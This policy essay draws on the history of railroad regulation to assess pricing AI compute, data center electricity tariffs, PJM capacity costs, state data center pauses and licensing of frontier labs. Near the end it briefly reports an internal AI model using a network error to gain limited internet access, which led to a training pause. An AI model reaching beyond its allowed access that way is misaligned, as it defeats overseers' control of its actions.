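A campus that draws one gigawatt costs about $41 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. About two thirds, or $27.3 billion, pays for chips and other computing equipment, and the remaining $13.7 billion pays for buildings and power connections. In this example, the buildings and power connections last 25 years, and the regulator allows an 8% return and has to decide how long the chips will last. The table shows the revenue the owner could collect in the first year, before electricity, staff and other operating costs.

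| Assumed chip life | Chip depreciation | Building and power depreciation | 8% return | First-year total | Chip cost not yet recovered after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $9.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $12.9 billion | Nothing |
| 5 years | $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $9.3 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 6 years | $4.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $8.4 billion | $13.7 billion |

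The campus holds roughly 420,000 chips. If customers rent each one for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time, the owner needs to charge about $3.60 per chip-hour if the chips last five years and $5.00 if they last three. Electricity adds comparatively little, since a gigawatt running all year costs about $530 million at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Railroad regulators mostly fought over the value of the property and the percentage return. Here, raising the return from 8% to 9% adds $410 million to the first-year total, while cutting the assumed chip life from five years to three adds $3.6 billion, or 39%. By comparison, a regulator who assumed that a railroad bridge would last 50 years when it lasted 48 got the yearly charge wrong by about 4%.

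If the regulator assumes the chips will last five years but newer ones make them uncompetitive after three, someone has to cover the remaining $10.9 billion. Charging it to customers would push them toward a competitor that owns no old chips, much as rising rail rates pushed freight onto trucks. Charging it to investors would make them demand a return above 8% on the next campus. If the regulator instead assumes three years and the chips last six, the early customers pay for all the chips and the later ones use them almost for free.

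The evidence on chip lives also changes faster than a regulator can hold hearings. Someone estimating chip life in October 2025, after H100 rents had fallen for two years, might reasonably have chosen three years. By March 2026 rents had risen by more than a third, and five or six years looked more plausible. Railroad rate disputes often took longer than those five months to reach a court.

Cloud companies would have a reason to claim a short chip life to regulators and a long one to shareholders, because a short life raises the price that a regulator allows and a long life raises reported profit. In 1906 Congress let the ICC ban railroads from keeping a second set of books. A regulator could likewise require a cloud company to use the same chip lives for its prices as for its published accounts, but the company would still choose the most important number, the chip life itself.

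The formula can also encourage overbuilding. If the regulator allows an 8% return and the company can raise money at 7%, each additional $41 billion campus earns shareholders an extra $410 million a year, as long as customers have to pay for the campus. Economists call this incentive the Averch-Johnson effect. It makes the formula a bad fit for a boom that may already be producing too many data centers.

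### What is the regulator pricing?

Under cost-of-service pricing, the regulator divides a company's total costs by the volume of service it sells, which an essay in American Affairs calls "one big division problem." A railroad could count tons and miles, and an electric company counts kilowatt-hours, which are the same whoever supplies them. A regulator of computing could at least set a price for an hour on a particular chip, but for models it is hard to say what the product is.

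AI prices could be regulated per token, but one model may need far more tokens than another to do the same job. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens to fix a software bug, so the repair costs 20 cents. Another costs $4 per million but uses 80,000, so the repair costs 32 cents. A regulator who capped token prices would favor the more expensive repair. A lab facing a cap could also train its model to produce longer answers. Regulating the price per task would avoid these problems, but the regulator would need a price for every kind of task and a way to check whether the model had done it properly.

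AI models also change too quickly for this kind of regulation. The ICC could take up to ten months to decide on a rate increase, while a leading model in Zhang and colleagues' data lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. A regulator as slow as the ICC would often set the price of a model that most customers had already left.

Research costs are harder to handle, because the regulator has to decide whether today's customers should pay for the next model. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year answering questions and $5 billion on research. If the regulator leaves out research, the allowed price covers only half of the lab's spending, and the lab stops developing new models. If the regulator includes it, customers pay for whatever the lab decides to try. Officials could approve only promising projects, but Goldstein and Salib object that even leading researchers disagree about which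 projects are promising. In their view, the industry finds out through many companies making large bets, most of which fail.

One country would have trouble regulating a lab's prices because the lab sells the same model around the world. If training costs $1 billion and 40% of the customers are American, an American regulator might allow the lab to collect $400 million from them. The lab would recover the other $600 million only if other countries let it charge enough, and each of them would prefer that someone else paid. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, makes a related point in his notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, that utilities are tied to their customers' location and the AI supply chain is not. A company can answer an American's question from a data center abroad, and Americans can download a foreign model whose price no American regulator has set.

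Some of these problems don't apply to a data center that sells computing to nearby customers, because it has a fixed location and a countable product. But its prices depend on how long its chips last, which is what a regulator is least able to predict.

### Posted prices, private discounts and captive customers

Governments could regulate how AI companies set prices without deciding what the prices should be. The simplest rule would require companies to publish their prices. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* says that Standard Oil secretly received railroad rebates of up to 50%, and credits published rates and standard accounts with ending such deals. But secret rebates continued under the 1887 publication rule until the Elkins Act added heavy fines, so a publication rule for AI would need a similar penalty.

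Publishing prices has another drawback in a market with three large sellers. Each can immediately see and match another's price cut, so none would gain much by cutting prices. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting contracts in confidence as companies sign them, then publishing average prices for small, medium and large customers six months later. The regulator would also learn whether prices for the same capability had stopped falling, which would be the clearest sign that Goldstein and Salib's argument no longer held.

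A ban on selective discounts would go further. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* explains that the neutrality rule Ramzanali and Rajan propose also covers prices. In his Senate testimony, Ramzanali said such a rule should apply to every provider that both supplies and competes with startups, whichever company is ahead. The discounts most worth banning are those tied to ownership. If a lab charges an independent coding-tool company $1 a task and charges a startup it has invested in 60 cents, the startup saves $60 a month on a subscriber who runs 150 tasks, a difference the independent company cannot make up by writing better software.

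Other private discounts often help customers. Secret price cuts kept breaking up the railroads' price agreements, and after the 1887 Act curbed those cuts, long-distance shippers paid more for a while. Banning every private discount could similarly raise prices for AI customers. A narrower rule would let a lab offer any discount if it offered the same terms to any customer making the same commitment and gave no special terms to companies in which it held a stake.

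Price limits make the most sense for customers who cannot switch suppliers, which is the approach Congress took to railroads in 1980. Most AI customers would not qualify, including a startup that can move its requests to another model within a few weeks. A hospital whose records system depends on one cloud company's proprietary database might qualify, as might a security firm that needs a restricted model only one lab sells.

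The railroads' threshold for review, a price of at least 180% of variable cost, would not work for labs. A lab that spends as much on research and training as on answering users has to charge 200% of its variable cost to break even, so officials could review almost every price it set. They could instead compare what a captive customer pays with what the same company charges similar customers who could easily leave. If the hospital pays $150,000 a month for a service that a comparable customer with a choice buys for $100,000, the company would have to justify the difference. This test uses prices that competition has already produced, so officials would not have to estimate how long a chip will last.

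Many customers are captive only until they have rewritten their software. Regulators could require a company that raises its price to keep the old price for these customers for, say, six months, which is long enough for most to switch. The hospital might take years to switch, so it would still need the comparison test.

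## Who pays for the power that data centers need

State officials already set much of what data centers pay for electricity, though no regulator sets the price of an AI model or an hour of computing. In most of the United States, only the local utility may run wires to a given customer, and a state commission approves its charges. The commission usually uses the same cost-of-service formula that regulators tried on railroads.

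Electric companies came to this arrangement much as railroads did. According to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), early private electric companies overbuilt, ran into financial trouble and merged. The industry then pushed for state regulation because it feared that cities would take the companies over.

### How one new customer changes everyone's bill

Suppose a developer asks a utility for 500 megawatts (MW), about as much as 425,000 homes use. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, then raises money from lenders and shareholders to build substations and new lines. Once the equipment is running, the state commission adds its cost to the utility's rate base, and customers pay for it over perhaps 40 years. The utility may bill the developer directly for equipment that nobody else uses. It adds the rest to its other costs and divides the total among all customers,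 largely by how much power each draws at the busiest hours.

Before the data center connects, this utility's grid costs $500 million a year and its customers draw 2,500 MW at the busiest hour, or $200,000 a year for each of those MW. A household that draws 3 kW at that hour pays $600 a year. New equipment costs one eighth of its purchase price each year in investor returns, depreciation and upkeep. The table shows the household's new yearly bill for the grid.

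| Price of the new equipment | Data center arrives and draws 500 MW | Data center never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $525 | $630 |
| $1 billion | $625 | $750 |

When the equipment is cheap, the data center saves the household $75 a year because it helps pay for the existing grid. When the equipment is expensive, the household pays $25 more, even though the data center arrives and pays the same rate as everyone else. If the data center never arrives, the household pays more in both cases. This extra charge is a stranded cost, meaning infrastructure spending that the expected users never cover.

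A commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for equipment it should not have built, and the shareholders then take the loss. But a utility that built at a customer's request can usually defend its decision. It also earns a return on what it builds, so it has little incentive to question a developer's plans.

Many of those plans are doubtful because developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project and build wherever they can get it first. Texas had requests from about 1,800 projects for 474,000 MW, more than five times the state's record demand, according to *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. When the state asked 377 companies for details, 28 replied. In August 2026 the governor froze approvals until the state could audit the list.

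### Towns that borrowed for railroads

American towns took a similar risk in the nineteenth century. A railroad company could often choose among several routes, so it asked the towns along each one for help. A town issued bonds and traded them for the railroad's shares, and the company sold the bonds to investors. If the railroad failed, the shares became worthless, but the town's taxpayers still owed the bondholders.

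The New York & Oswego Midland Railroad wound across New York State, partly to reach towns that had offered bonds. It finished its line in 1873 and went bankrupt the same year. Dubuque, Iowa, stopped paying interest on its railroad bonds, and Iowa's highest court ruled that the legislature had never had the power to let cities issue them. The U.S. Supreme Court made Dubuque pay anyway in *Gelpcke v. City of Dubuque* (1864), because investors had bought the bonds when Iowa's courts still considered them valid. In St. Clair County, Missouri, the promised railroad never came, and some county officials went to jail rather than collect the tax that a federal court had ordered.

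Towns that issued bonds to buy railroad shares had more say than a utility's customers do. Their voters usually approved the bonds, and the towns' shares would have gained value if the railroad had done well. A household has no vote on a new substation, and the most it can gain is a slightly lower bill.

Ohio ended the practice early, in its 1851 constitution, which barred towns and counties from buying shares in private companies or lending them credit. An electric utility cannot simply refuse a new customer, because, like a common carrier, it has a duty to serve customers in its territory. States have instead tried to make the new customer carry more of the risk.

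### Minimum payments, collateral and exit fees

A large-load tariff sets special electricity prices and contract terms for very large users. It usually requires a minimum payment, so that a customer pays for most of the capacity it reserved even if it uses less. It also fixes the length of the contract, charges an exit fee to customers that leave early, and requires collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, which the utility can keep if the customer stops paying. By one count that Depp cites, utilities set up at least 38 such tariffs between 2018 and early 2026, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026.

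AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, has one of the best-known sets of terms for data centers. Central Ohio's demand peaked at about 4,000 MW in 2023. Data centers had signed up for another 4,000 MW by 2030, and developers had proposed 30,000 MW more, according to News From The States. AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in the area while it worked out new terms. On July 9, 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered the company to adopt them (PUCO, 2025).

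The tariff covers new data centers above 25 MW. For up to 12 years, they must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, compared with 65% under the earlier rules. During the first four years, while a site fills up, the utility bases the payments on 50%, then 65%, 80% and 90% of the reserved load. The law firm Vorys explains that data centers must post more collateral unless they have a strong credit rating and plenty of cash. A customer can leave early by paying three years of minimum charges, though Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports that this option is available only after the eighth year.

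Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed these terms and backed a rival proposal. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official advocate for households, objected in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rival proposal would have moved more of the cost onto residential bills. The commission rejected that proposal.

AEP Ohio later reported that requests for power had fallen from 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW. The size of the drop suggests that many of the original requests were speculative, but some real projects may also have moved to utilities with easier terms.

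Virginia went further than Ohio in November 2025, when its commission approved a new class of customer for Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers. From January 2027, customers of 25 MW or more that use power steadily will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the wires capacity and 60% of the power plant capacity they reserve. The Ohio tariff has no charge for power plant capacity because AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not generate it. It is too early to measure any effect on requests in Virginia.

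In the earlier example, suppose the 500 MW data center opens but draws only 200 MW. If the new equipment cost $200 million, the price is $175,000 per MW a year. The data center would owe $35 million a year without a minimum payment and $74 million with Ohio's. Other customers would have to cover $52.5 million a year without the minimum and $13 million with it.

If the same data center leaves after eight years, it pays an exit fee of $223 million, which covers the $160 million of the equipment's cost that the utility has yet to recover. If the equipment cost $1 billion, the fee is about $266 million and the unrecovered cost is $800 million. Other customers would have to pay the remaining $534 million unless someone else took over the connection.

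Minimum payments work well when a customer exaggerates its needs or abandons a connection that cost little to build, but less well when the equipment will last much longer than the contract. Entergy, the utility that serves Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, projects that its agreements with Meta will bring customers about $2.65 billion in benefits over 20 years, but the gas-fired plants it is building for the campus could run for longer than that.

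Collateral matters because the company that signs the contract may have few assets of its own, as with the special-purpose vehicles that own many data centers. The Ohio commission changed the settlement to let a financial sponsor post the collateral only if it also signs the contract.

### Capacity prices

A data center can also raise other people's bills while paying its own in full, because it competes with them for power. The clearest evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions where power plant owners promise to be available during the busiest hours of a future year. Every winning plant gets the same price, including those that opened decades ago, and suppliers pass the cost on to households and businesses.

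| Year of delivery | Price per MW per day | Estimated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap in effect |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap in effect |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

PJM published the first two prices, and the rest come from an investment newsletter, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would have paid about $32 for capacity in the first of these years and will pay about $356 in the last, or $27 more a month.

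In its latest auction, in July 2026, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity for $16.4 billion, 6,831 MW less than it thinks the region needs. Only 525 MW came from new plants or upgrades, so nearly all the money will go to existing plants. Gayed blames the price cap for discouraging builders. Without the cap, the same capacity would have cost about $28 billion, so customers would have paid nearly $12 billion more for a year in which few new plants could open anyway.

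Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, reran the 2025/26 auction without data centers and concluded that existing and expected data centers accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost. Over the three auctions from 2025/26 to 2027/28, it attributed $23.1 billion to them, about half of the total.

Depp thinks critics blame data centers for too much. He cites a report by the consultancy E3. E3 attributed roughly half of the price increase between 2024/25 and 2025/26 to growth in peak demand, mostly from data centers, and the other half to plant closures, changes in PJM's rules and other limits on supply. PJM lost more than 9,000 MW of generating capacity between 2023 and 2025. An industry group, the Data Center Coalition, paid for E3's report.

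The two estimates are closer than they look. Suppose a region has 8,000 MW to spare, data centers use 5,000 MW, and closures remove another 5,000 MW. Either change alone would leave a surplus and a low price, but together they cause a shortage. Rerunning the auction without the data centers would eliminate the whole price increase, and so would rerunning it without the closures. The monitor's method is right for estimating what customers would have saved without the data centers, but it does not show that data centers were the only cause.

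The evidence on total electricity bills is also mixed. Phenomenal World reports that average bills in Pennsylvania rose 13% in one year and that utilities nationwide requested a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025. It attributes the problem to decades of poor planning. Depp cites E3's finding that data centers had received no systematic subsidy in the past, and research linking growth in electricity sales from 2015 to 2024 with slightly lower rates. Georgia's commission expects new large customers to help cut a typical household's bill by about $50 a year.

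Most of the favorable evidence comes from years when the grid had spare capacity, or from forecasts by utilities and regulators. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers were paying their share of current costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Households in PJM are already paying more because of data centers, though the exact amount is unsettled.

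In March 2026, data center developers signed a pledge at the White House to shield households from higher electricity prices. A developer could keep that promise in its own contract and still push up the auction price for everyone else. Only new supply or lower demand brings that price down. In October, Google agreed to buy 890 MW from upgrades at Constellation's nuclear plants, which will add to the region's supply, but a second agreement for 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants adds none.

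### What federal regulators have decided

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and the high-voltage lines that carry electricity between states. The states decide how utilities divide those costs among households, factories and data centers. This split in authority, much like the one *Wabash* created for railroads in 1886, has determined the outcome of several disputes over data centers.

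Some developers want to build data centers beside a power plant and connect on the plant's side of its grid connection, an arrangement called co-location. Because the data center would then draw its power without using most of the grid, its owner would like to pay less for the grid. But the data center may still need the grid when the plant shuts down. In 2024 FERC rejected an expanded arrangement of this kind between Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

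On December 18, 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers beside power plants and offer three new kinds of service, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025) explains. The first is temporary and lets a data center connect before the utility finishes upgrading the grid, if it accepts interruptions. The second guarantees a fixed amount of power, and the third can be interrupted whenever the grid is strained. If a 500 MW data center beside a reactor buys 100 MW of guaranteed service, it pays for 100 MW of grid capacity and must cut its use to 100 MW when the reactor stops. FERC largely upheld the order on June 18, 2026 and set terms for the new services, but it told PJM to revise other parts of its rules.

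The same day, FERC also addressed large customers that are not beside a power plant. In October 2025, the Energy Secretary had asked it to consider a national rule, including whether large users should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need. FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to defend or change their existing rules. It left the national proposal open, so regions without such an operator still have no new federal rule, as White & Case notes.

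In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC proposed to count any new site of at least 50 MW on a high-voltage line as a large load. It was concerned that PJM had no standard contract making these customers responsible for the cost of their upgrades, and no public list of those costs. It also suggested that PJM finish studying each request within 60 to 90 days and be able to disconnect a large load remotely in an emergency.

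Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order did not settle who pays for the upgrades. FERC answered that states decide what households pay. That is only partly reassuring, because PJM spreads some of the cost of its largest lines across the whole region. A household in Ohio can be charged for a line that serves data centers in Virginia, and Ohio's commission cannot refuse the charge.

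The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, and FERC still has to rule on them. PJM wants to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would take at least four times as long as FERC suggested, but it would let PJM see whether a new plant could supply a new data center nearby.

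PJM has had less success with the shortage itself. In August it proposed that new data centers of 50 MW or more should be the first to lose power in an emergency unless they brought new supply. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it would have dictated which retail customers lose power, a decision that belongs to the states. FERC accepted only a definition of large loads and a registry to track them, and PJM may try again. FERC also denied a complaint from the market monitor, which wanted PJM to make large customers wait until there was enough power for them.

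PJM also plans a one-time purchase of new generating capacity at an average price of up to $555 per MW per day. FERC accepted the basic design on September 29 but suspended it until February 28, 2027, while it considers who should pay. PJM first planned to buy 6,800 MW, but it might need only 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for data centers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum average price, that would reduce the cost from about $1.4 billion a year to about $130 million.

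The smaller figure also casts doubt on the July auction, which fell short by almost exactly the 6,800 MW that PJM first planned to buy. If many of the expected data centers never open, households will have paid a shortage price to prepare for them, and minimum payments will not refund that money. The Energy Department has urged PJM to track which projects are reduced, delayed or cancelled, so that PJM can charge the cost of new plants to the customers that asked for them.

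If FERC lets PJM spread the cost of the purchase over the whole region, households will pay for plants meant for data centers. If PJM bills only the utilities that expect new data centers, each state commission will still have to pass the charge on to the data centers. Virginia can do that through its minimum payment for power plants, but Ohio would need another charge because its tariff covers only wires.

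## Permission to build: railroad certificates and data center limits

A power tariff can make a developer pay for a data center that fails, but it does not stop anyone from building one. In 1920 Congress gave the ICC the power to stop railroads from building. From the end of May that year, an interstate railroad needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity from the commission to build, extend or abandon a line. In 2026 New York, Texas and Pennsylvania set their own limits on new data centers, and some politicians want federal control over the companies that train the most capable AI models.

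### The rule of 1920

States used certificates first. Cato Institute's *Con Job*, a libertarian critique, traces them to Massachusetts in the 1880s and notes that other states soon adopted them, often for streetcar lines. Supporters said certificates prevented wasteful duplication and ruinous competition. Cato argues that they exist to restrict competition and let established companies charge more.

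Congress created the certificate requirement for railroads in the *Transportation Act of 1920*, which also set a target return for them. When a railroad applied, the ICC sent a copy of the application to the governor of each state the line would cross, and a notice ran for three weeks in a newspaper in every county along the route. The commission could approve all or part of the line and attach conditions. If a railroad started building without a certificate, any "party in interest", including a competing railroad, could ask a court to stop the work. Managers who knowingly allowed such construction faced a fine of up to $5,000 or up to three years in prison.

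The rule exempted sidings and short industrial tracks within one state. It also exempted street, suburban and interurban electric railways that were not part of a steam railroad.

A dispute near Dallas shows why Congress wanted the rule. The Texas & Pacific served an industrial district west of the city, and the Santa Fe planned a seven-and-a-half-mile line to six plants there that produced 80% of the district's freight. The line would cost $510,000 and divert more than $500,000 a year in revenue from the Texas & Pacific. It was an excellent investment for the Santa Fe, but the plants already had a railroad, so most of the line's income would have come at the expense of the Texas & Pacific.

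The Santa Fe called the line an industrial track and did not apply for a certificate, but in *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Gulf, Colorado & Santa Fe Railway* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was an extension into a competitor's territory and needed one. Justice Brandeis wrote that building unnecessary lines wasted resources and that the public might have to pay for the waste. In 1933, the Court wrote that unneeded lines had ruined some railroads and left many others unable to count on surviving a bad year.

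### A refusal in the Carolinas

The Act did not define "public convenience and necessity", so the ICC decided case by case. Its refusal to grant the Piedmont & Northern a certificate shows how such decisions could benefit an existing railroad.

The company ran about 128 miles of electric railway in two separate pieces, one in North Carolina and one in South Carolina. In 1926 its shareholders voted to build another 128 miles, which would join the two pieces and continue north to Winston-Salem. Both state governments supported the plan, as did cities and counties along the route, but the Southern Railway and six other railroads opposed it.

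The ICC refused in April 1928 because the new lines would closely parallel the Southern's and existing railroads already served the area adequately. In *Piedmont & N. Ry. Co. v. United States* (1929), a federal court found considerable local demand for the line and signs that it would improve service and help industry grow. But the court also found that the new railroad would take much of its business from the old ones, and it could not overrule the commission on a question of fact. The company also claimed the exemption for interurban electric railways, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that claim in 1932 and upheld an injunction against building.

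The ICC had asked whether the existing railroads could carry the freight. That test did not help shippers who wanted a second railroad so they could bargain over service.

But existing railroads did not always win. In the late 1920s three railroads applied to build through the narrow valley of the Guyandot River, in West Virginia's coal country. Their plans totaled about 149 miles of line, of which the ICC approved about 51, including a link of ten and a half miles that let the Norfolk & Western keep competing with the Chesapeake & Ohio for coal going west. The Chesapeake & Ohio sued, arguing that the commission could not approve a line just to preserve competition, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1931. The certificate worked as Congress intended, preventing two thirds of the proposed construction while leaving coal mines a choice of railroads. It also took more than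 three years from the first application to the decision.

### A late rule and slow exits

The certificate rule came after the railroads had stopped growing. Construction peaked in 1887, and the network was longest in 1916, at 254,000 miles, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Rail Track Mileage and Number of Class I Rail Carriers*. GAO, Congress's audit agency, puts the peak slightly later, at almost 260,000 miles in 1920. By 1973 the network had shrunk to about 203,555 miles.

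GAO also reports that railroads abandoned about 1,250 miles a year over that period. Based on these figures, railroads built at most about 10,000 miles of new line in 53 years, compared with almost 75,000 in the 1880s alone. The certificate rule explains only a little of that drop, because most places worth reaching already had a railroad and trucks were taking the most valuable freight.

The rule probably mattered more for abandonments. The ICC could be flexible at first. In 1924 it let the Colorado & Southern drop a branch that was losing money, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision over Colorado's objections. But a later GAO report describes a "long and costly" process in which the commission generally made railroads keep operating lines they wanted to close. The Baltimore & Ohio applied in December 1971 to abandon a 73-mile branch in southern Illinois, and in January 1973 an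 administrative law judge recommended refusing. Railroads still closed a lot of track, an average of 1,250 miles a year, so delay was a bigger problem than outright refusal. Laws of 1976 and 1980 set shorter time limits for deciding these cases.

### New York, Texas and Pennsylvania

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill and instead issued her own order on July 14, with a threshold of 50 megawatts. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a delay of up to one year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says the order has no fixed deadline and lasts until the state finishes a study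 of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

The order cites nearly 12,000 megawatts of data center requests, more than 8,000 of which arrived in 2025. It pauses only discretionary environmental permits, and local governments can keep issuing their own approvals. It counts buildings on adjoining sites together, so a developer cannot avoid the pause by splitting one campus into smaller ones. But two 49-megawatt sites in different towns would not be paused, and Davis Polk advises clients to consider redesigning projects to stay under 50 megawatts.

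Depp reports that Texas Governor Greg Abbott's August freeze on new grid connections covers data centers, which made up about 90% of the state's list of power requests.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro first offered faster permits, tax breaks and state help to developers that met his standards on power supply, labor and community benefits. In June the state House voted 134 to 68 to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act. In August Shapiro signed an executive order that put some limits on data center development, which Zweifel-Keegan calls a complete reversal.

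| Rule | Main purpose | What it restricts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC certificate, 1920 | Prevent unneeded lines and protect service | Building, extending or abandoning interstate railroad lines | Sidings within one state, separate electric railways |
| New York order, July 2026 | Study effects on power, water, air and neighbors | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Sites mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing, and applications completed before the order |
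| Texas freeze, August 2026 | Find out which power requests are real | Approval of grid connections for data centers | Probably sites that make all their own power |
| Pennsylvania standards, 2026 | Secure power supply and local benefits | Access to faster permits and tax breaks | Developers willing to do without them |

None of the three states set out to limit what AI can do. New York's research exemption could even cover some of the work that most worries people concerned about AI risk, if a frontier lab persuaded officials that a data center for training experimental models was mainly a research site.

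A small part of New York's order shares the railroad certificate's purpose. It directs officials to consider an insurance pool, funded by data centers, against the risk of stranded costs. Texas is also trying to find out how much of the demand is real.

### Neighbors and consent

Hundreds of American localities have adopted or started a pause, ban or limit on data centers, according to Zweifel-Keegan, and legislators in at least 14 states besides New York proposed statewide pauses in 2026. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of American adults opposed data centers in their area, up from 49% in the spring. Opposition was 69% among Democrats, 54% among Republicans and 53% among independents. In July, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community. Both questions were about nearby data centers, so the results don't measure support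 for a statewide pause.

Towns usually wanted a railroad, and some borrowed money to get one. A data center brings its neighbors noise, heavy water use and new power lines, while most of its customers live elsewhere. Zweifel-Keegan describes a common pattern in which residents learn of a project late, form a Facebook group, fill the zoning hearings and demand a moratorium.

The 1920 Act dealt with late discovery more simply, by requiring each application to be published in every county it affected before work could start. A state could require the same for data centers, with each application naming the eventual tenant and the expected power and water use. That would not satisfy residents who oppose any data center, but it would end the secrecy that even Depp, who opposes moratoriums, says has deepened public distrust.

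Depp's main objection is that a pause builds no power plants and only sends data centers elsewhere. This is largely right for New York. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation* points out that the state's pause matters much less than one in a bigger market would. Virginia alone had 11,275 megawatts in operation. Depp prefers deposits, construction deadlines and proof that a developer controls its site. Those would suit Texas, where the problem is speculative requests, but they would not reduce noise or help a town that does not want the project at all.

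### Would a certificate prevent too many data centers?

A national certificate for data centers would directly target overbuilding, but officials would need a way to decide which ones the country needs. In *Purcell v. United States* (1942), the Supreme Court approved of weighing a line's cost against its "reasonably predictable revenues". The ICC could make a fair guess at a coal railroad's revenues by counting the mines along its route. Nobody has a comparable way to predict what customers will pay for computing in 2030.

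The evidence of need would also look strongest during a boom, when caution mattered most. In 2026 chips are scarce and rents are rising, so almost any developer could show that existing data centers are not enough. If demand fell a few years later, developers would stop building without being told to. The commission could help only by adding up all the developers' forecasts during the boom, and regulators can do that with financial disclosure alone.

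Certificates would give established companies a hearing at which to oppose new competitors. The hyperscalers could argue, as the Southern Railway did, that existing service was adequate. Several generations of chips would come out during a three-year case like the one in the Guyandot valley.

### Licensing labs and training runs

A different group of proposals would require permission to develop powerful AI because the models could be dangerous. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses for developers of advanced general-purpose models. Representative Jayapal's proposed federal charters would amount to a license for the whole company. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework calls for enforceable safety standards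 and continuous independent testing (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*).

A licensing system needs a rule for who must have a license, and one option is a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A 2025 California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training computation is fairly easy to measure, but better training methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models.

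Another option is to regulate an activity, such as using AI to build better AI. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that a ban on this could work without a clear definition. He asks whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a lab's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He prefers rules that require a lab to test a model before using it to develop the next one, but he doesn't think the lab's own assessment would be enough. He warns against copying credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose mortgage securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad ones.

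Railroad certificates suggest two further precautions for safety licenses. The law should list the safety conditions, because the railroad standard of "public convenience and necessity" left the commission to decide what counted. Competitors should be able to submit evidence about danger but not to argue that the country already has enough labs. Otherwise a license could become a way to keep new companies out.

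Labs have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused some training after an internal model used a network error to get limited internet access in September 2026, according to Lorica. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company is continuing smaller research, but it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

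The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and other labs have not stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile if it produces better security, which the estimate does not measure. But the estimate suggests that a pause by one company, or on one part of the work, postpones dangerous capabilities by far less than the length of the pause.

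### What control of buildings can do about risk

Limits on data centers have the same weakness, and several others. The Piedmont & Northern could not move its line abroad, because the line was meant to connect Charlotte with Winston-Salem. But a lab can train a model in almost any country with enough power and chips and then sell it to Americans.

A cap on electricity also does not cap computing. New York's order covers construction and expansion, so an owner could probably still replace old racks with new ones inside an existing building. If chips did 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, a site with fixed power would do almost four times as much after four years.

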